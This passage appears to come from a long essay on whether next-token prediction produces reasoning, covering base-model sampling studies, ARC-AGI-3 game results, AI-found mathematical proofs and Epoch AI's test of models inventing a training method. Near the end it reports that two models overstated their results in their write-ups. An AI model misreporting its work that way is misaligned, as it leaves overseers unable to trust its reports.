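One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may hit on the right answer by luck. The 30 problems came from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right answer to a given problem at least once in 256 tries about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 school arithmetic problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program written by lucky guessing is very unlikely to pass all the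 tests. But the programming and visual experiments started from models that had already had some post-training, so they are weaker evidence about prediction alone.

A smaller test supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 arithmetic problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. Its base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

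These results suggest that the base model could already produce valid solutions to competition problems after pre-training, if only occasionally. That makes prediction look more capable, though people sometimes cite the results as evidence that reasoning models don't really reason. The base model was still much less useful, since it couldn't identify which of its hundreds of attempts was right.

### Changing only the sampling

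Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got more reliable answers from base models without training them further and without a checker. They changed how the program draws a text from the model's probabilities. It favors texts that the model considers likely as a whole, giving each one a weight of

P(text)⁴

Suppose opening A has one possible continuation, which gives a full sequence with probability 0.40, and opening B has two, which give sequences with probability 0.30 each. Ordinary sampling chooses B 60 percent of the time. With the new weights, A gets 0.40⁴ = 0.0256 and B gets 2 × 0.30⁴ = 0.0162, so the program chooses A 61 percent of the time. The new method takes into account where each opening leads, whereas raising the probabilities of the two openings to the fourth power would favor B, which would be chosen 84 percent of the time.

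Nobody can list every possible text, so the program approximates these weights. It picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. This takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as writing a single answer.

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, one base model scored 49.6 percent with ordinary sampling and 74.8 percent with the new method, close to the 78.5 percent it reached after reinforcement learning. Making each token choice less random was alone enough to raise the score to 69.0 percent. The new method did better than reinforcement learning on programming problems, but this is weaker evidence because the training had covered only mathematics. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster program that matched or exceeded the new method's scores in 13 of 16 comparisons.

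If these results held generally, most of what reinforcement learning adds would already be in the base model's probabilities. They don't seem to hold for harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on other models. On MATH500 it recovered only 18 to 27 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning, and on the AIME it brought no consistent improvement.

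### A few borrowed tokens

Zhang and colleagues then ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the answer, but whenever the two models' most probable tokens differed, the program used the trained model's choice. This affected only about 4 percent of tokens. They also tried simpler changes:

| Change to the base model | Correct on one attempt |
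|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Insert "Wait" according to a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Begin with "Alright", as the trained model does | 13.2% |
| Begin with "Alright" and use the base model's own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| Use the trained model's choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% |
| Full reinforcement learning, for comparison | 19.3% |

Borrowing a few tokens therefore recovered about nine-tenths of the improvement. Most of the replacements Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording, and only a small share were words like "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by rule lowered the score, so the benefit seems to depend on choosing the right token at the right point.

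This doesn't mean that reinforcement learning contributed little. A beginner could win many games of chess with a coach who corrected one move in 25. Each token taken from the trained model also changed what the base model wrote next, and the answers became almost twice as long. But the base model could write the other 96 percent of a good solution itself. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 percent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 percent. The two combined solved 67.5 percent, significantly more than the trained model alone, though the lead over the base model could be chance. So the trained model's choices helped even on problems it rarely solved alone.

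### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds something new

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the larger trained models kept a clear lead over their base models as the number of attempts increased. But the test stopped at 16 attempts, and the base models in Yue's experiments often needed far more to catch up.

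Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, allowed up to 1,024 attempts and got mixed results. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, their models often solved fewer math problems within that limit. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, one model's score rose from 34 to 51 percent. They also cite Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), who reported that prolonged training broadened the range of problems a model could solve.

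A model can solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts without learning a new strategy. If a base model has a 0.01 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 10 percent chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the chance per attempt to 1 percent, the model will almost certainly solve the problem in as many attempts. Cheng and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that training can increase the number of problems solved this way by making rare strategies more common, or reduce it by suppressing them.

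The paper also compares the models' strategies. In 12.7 percent of its answers, the trained model used an approach that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, whereas 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search. The base model may already have been able to use these strategies, because 16 answers are a small sample. A strategy that it used 2 percent of the time would be missing from all 16 about 72 percent of the time.

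Another reported expansion relied on solutions from a stronger teacher. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the problems at or beyond its limit. They trained the model to imitate the teacher's solutions to a few of these, then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The result shows that post-training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but not that the model could have discovered the new methods by itself.

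### Prediction within post-training

Training a model to imitate a teacher's worked solutions is still next-token prediction. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This fits the theory that spelling out the steps makes hard tasks learnable. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to credit the improvement to next-token prediction alone.

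Reinforcement learning can also have prediction as its goal. In Shen, Xu and colleagues' *BOW* (2025), a model reads part of a story and writes out its reasoning about what word could come next. A second model, which sees only that reasoning, then predicts the word. The first model's reward is the probability the second gives to the word the author used, so it learns from reasoning it wrote itself, even though the goal is to predict existing text. On ten tests of reasoning, models trained this way did about as well as the originals, while models trained on the same passages with ordinary next-token prediction did worse on nearly all of them.

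The experiments with many attempts and altered sampling all used fairly small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters. They give good evidence that training on prediction alone can produce some valid multi-step reasoning, and that reinforcement learning makes it much more reliable. It is still unsettled whether much longer reinforcement learning gives the largest models methods that their base models would practically never produce.

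## Unfamiliar games and open mathematical problems

A high score on competition mathematics may come from general ability or from a lot of training on similar problems. To tell which, researchers need tasks that a model could not have practiced. They have designed games unlike any existing ones and tested models on unsolved mathematical problems.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He objected to measuring it by skill alone, because a developer can produce skill at almost any single task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one learned in 50 games and the other needed 5,000. Their skill is the same, but the first person learned far more from each game. In simplified form,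 Chollet's measure is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the learner has already encountered. Priors are what the learner knows at the start, and experience is what it sees while learning. Block's table of conversations would score close to zero despite its perfect replies, because the programmers entered every reply in advance.

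The definition requires a test to use unfamiliar tasks, because on a familiar task an observer can't tell how much of the skill the system already had. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An expert who solves hard problems in one field but never learns anything outside it still seems intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical concern that a test built on the definition may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle.

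Chollet's test, ARC, began as a set of such puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), larger models with more pre-training made little progress on these puzzles. Scores rose in late 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, and in March 2026 the newest models still did poorly if they had to answer without reasoning first. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, concludes that pre-training gives a model only memorized patterns and blends of them. A milder explanation is that a model can't do enough sequential computation without a chain of thought.

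The ARC puzzles also stopped being unfamiliar. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" in its chain of thought, using the number that ARC assigns to green. The prompt had not mentioned ARC or its color code, so the model's training data probably included many ARC puzzles.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. The model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move. In one game, the player has to discover that certain cells lengthen, shorten or rotate colored parts. Another is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

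The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, so that a player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. To keep the games novel, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level. So the foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games doesn't mean that every person can.

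Unlike in pre-training, the model has to act to find things out, and its score depends on how many actions it takes:

level score = (actions a person needed / actions the model needed)²

If a person needed 10 actions to finish a level and the model needed 100, the model gets 1 percent for that level. If it needed twice as many actions as the person, it gets 25 percent. The foundation stopped models after five times the human number of actions, so a finished level was worth at least about 4 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the launch, scored 0.5 percent overall, so it can't have finished more than about an eighth of the levels, weighted as in the score, which counts later levels more heavily.

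### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The November figures come from two newsletter posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
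| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.2% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | |

With the adapted setup and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions on 96 percent of levels than the median for people who finished the level. On average, it used about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

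The number of actions does not reflect how much money a run cost or how much the system had learned beforehand. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $18,800, or $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on the ARC tests could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Chollet's formula also divides by everything the learner knew beforehand, and Astra had trained on far more text than any tester could read. ARC-AGI-3 counts only what happens within the game, so it shows that Astra learns a new game from little play but does not show how much preparation that ability required.

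### What the adapted setup contributed

The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes and drops its private chain of thought before the next move. OpenAI had complained about this in July. The adapted setup keeps the private reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that these two changes raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games and cut its output to a sixth of the previous amount. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that model solves all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

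The adapted setup, which raised the score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, let the model remember its own reasoning, as the human testers could. It contained no strategies. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap between the two scores as a reason to distrust the higher one. (A harness is the software around a model.) Some harnesses do deserve this suspicion. Researchers who had seen a few of the public games built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another, presumably because their strategies suited only the first.

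Astra's scores at different reasoning levels support this reading. It scored at least 96.7 percent at every level with the adapted setup, but between 17.5 and 62.7 percent with the standard one. The standard setup therefore seems to measure largely how well a model writes notes to itself. ARC Prize still thinks a truly general system should manage with notes alone, and now publishes scores from both setups.

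Astra's notes were compact. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colored parts of the game. Other notes recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans. A chain of thought can misdescribe how a model reached its answer, but in the standard setup Astra had little besides these notes to carry its discoveries from one move to the next. When researchers also let Astra run code, it wrote a maze solver, extended it to handle guards and patrols, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This looks much more like building a model of the game than recalling one.

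The games are still a narrow test because their rules and goals are fixed, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Developers have had 25 public games since March and could have trained models on imitations of them. The private games are designed to use different mechanisms, which limits how much such training would help.

### The unit distance problem

Open mathematical problems are unfamiliar in a stronger sense, since no text contains the answer. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of 1 gives about 2n pairs, because most points have four nearest neighbors and each pair involves two points.

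A finer grid does better. Each point in a large grid has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Four lie straight along its row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². If the whole grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, and there are about 6n pairs. Using a distance of 65 instead gives 36 neighbors and about 18n pairs. By choosing ever better distances for ever larger grids, Erdős reached

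n^(1 + C / log log n)

for some constant C. The extra part of the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the exponent must always approach 1. Most experts believed him.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had proved the conjecture false. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least

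n^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. That sounds tiny, but it doesn't shrink, so the new arrangements eventually overtake the grids. The model could not have succeeded by drawing points and counting, because the conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit, and no single arrangement can refute it.

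### How the construction works

One can treat the grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this system, 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Choosing two factors, with repeats allowed, gives three products:

(2 + i)² = 3 + 4i

(2 + i)(2 − i) = 5

(2 − i)² = 3 − 4i

All three lie at a distance of 5 from zero, and quarter turns of each produce the 12 neighbors. Using more primes that split this way gives more combinations and therefore more neighbors.

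Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of ever larger number systems. In a larger system, the same prime can split into more factors. The number of points and the number of neighbors per point then both grow exponentially with the size of the system, so the gain in the exponent stays fixed. The proof starts with points in a space of many dimensions and projects them onto the plane. Results from the 1960s guarantee that suitable number systems exist.

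### How mathematicians checked it and what they found new

The model was a general-purpose reasoning model, and OpenAI had given it a collection of Erdős's problems. It generated the mathematics of the proof in one attempt, and people later used OpenAI's Codex to improve the writing. Nine outside mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, then examined the proof and published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check the argument, wrote that it didn't take long to be convinced. The model had made some things harder than necessary. For example, it used several primes, and Sawin noticed that one was enough.

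According to Alon and colleagues, most of the ingredients already existed, and the new one was letting the number systems grow. Sawin explained that people had missed this because the method gives exactly the bound Erdős found in any fixed number system, so nothing suggests that a larger system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He had thought of using larger and larger ones, but that seemed intimidating and such attempts often fail.

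Arul Shankar credited the model with "original ingenious ideas", but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Both descriptions seem right, since the model combined old tools in a new way, as human mathematicians do in much of their good work.

The result also counts against the idea that a model can only repeat what its training text makes likely. People who wrote about this problem mostly assumed that Erdős was right, so the most likely continuation would have been an attempt to prove his conjecture. Shankar noted that most of the model's chain of thought was a search for a counterexample instead.

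### The Riemann hypothesis and proof checkers

Larger results followed within months. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. In September, as Computational Complexity (2026) describes, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

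The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. The proof is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

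Within a day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The volunteers confirmed four things:

- The Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code compiles.
- The theorem it proves is the same as that statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

The Lean statement must match the real hypothesis because a computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirms that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof adds no other assumptions. Proof checkers can have bugs, and AI models found several in 2026. One of the checkers used on this proof, described in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), comes with a formal proof of its own correctness.

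A checker certifies that an argument is valid, whoever or whatever produced it, but doesn't show what ability was needed to find it. The certificate does rule out luck, because if each line had a one in a million chance of error, the chance of 17 million correct lines in a row would be about 4 in 100 million. Authors who write in Lean can run the checker on each part and repair whatever fails, much as the system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks caught each wrong move. But the checker only rejects bad steps, so something else still has to propose good ones.

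A valid proof also doesn't have to explain anything. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof for people to read, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet know why. By contrast, Alon and colleagues could reduce the unit distance proof to a few pages.

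### Search at scale

Skeptics can answer that AI systems succeed by trying an enormous number of things. Litt observed that the best independent AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A system with a 1 percent chance of solving each problem will solve at least one of 300 about 95 percent of the time. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warned that the published success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. One famous result is therefore weak evidence of a model's usual reliability.

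The same may hold for ideas within one problem. Tim Gowers at first misunderstood the news and thought that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had disproved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. To make this more precise, he proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it:

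difficulty ≈ 2ᵏ + t

Here k is the length of the hints in bits, and t is the time the expert needs after receiving them. Anyone without the hints can try all 2ᵏ possibilities, which is 1,024 attempts for 10 bits and about a trillion for 40 bits. Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needs only a few short hints, such as "look for a counterexample" and "generalize the best known construction". He thought some celebrated human proofs would need many more.

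This is a good argument that patience and wide knowledge gave the model an advantage, but it doesn't show that the model wasn't reasoning. People also try approaches that fail before they find a proof, and whoever tries an approach has to carry it out well enough to see whether it works. Gowers himself saw no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model searched less efficiently than people do. He expected AI systems to soon solve many problems that would be harder to explain away.

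### Human guidance and other training

People also contributed to some of these results. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the unit distance proof, though it is a much greater result. But people still chose the unit distance problem. Wood thought the right group of experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

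The most direct objection to crediting next-token prediction is that prediction was only part of the training. Williamson writes that post-training turns a raw predictor into something whose mathematics is sometimes correct. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks that reasoning models do well where the base model knows the subject and training can use exact feedback on right and wrong answers. Mathematics meets both conditions. These successes refute the claim that a system which begins as a text predictor, and writes one token at a time, can never find anything new, but they don't show that prediction alone leads to discovery, or that the same models would do as well in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

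### Inventing a training method

Machine learning research is a harder case because experiments are slow and their results are noisy. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15 percent of that method's improvement, although the models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

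GPT-5.6 Sol reached the 15 percent, and Claude Fable 5 reached 2 percent. According to Owen's full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully match the human method. They had already learned about that method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

The researchers chose this one problem in advance, whereas the unit distance proof was the outstanding success from a long list. A fair comparison would need the models' success rate on many problems in each field. The human method was also a success that Epoch AI picked out afterward, and most ideas human researchers try don't work either. Still, the result is a useful check on what the proofs suggest, because GPT-5.6 Sol could solve a famous problem in mathematics yet make little progress on a research question where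 no checker could verify its steps.

AI can speed up research without inventing such methods. In a November report, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with wide uncertainty. Owen and Bye accept that AI can already write research software, create training data and improve a system against a fixed measure, but they doubt that it can yet carry a whole research project from the first idea to a result.
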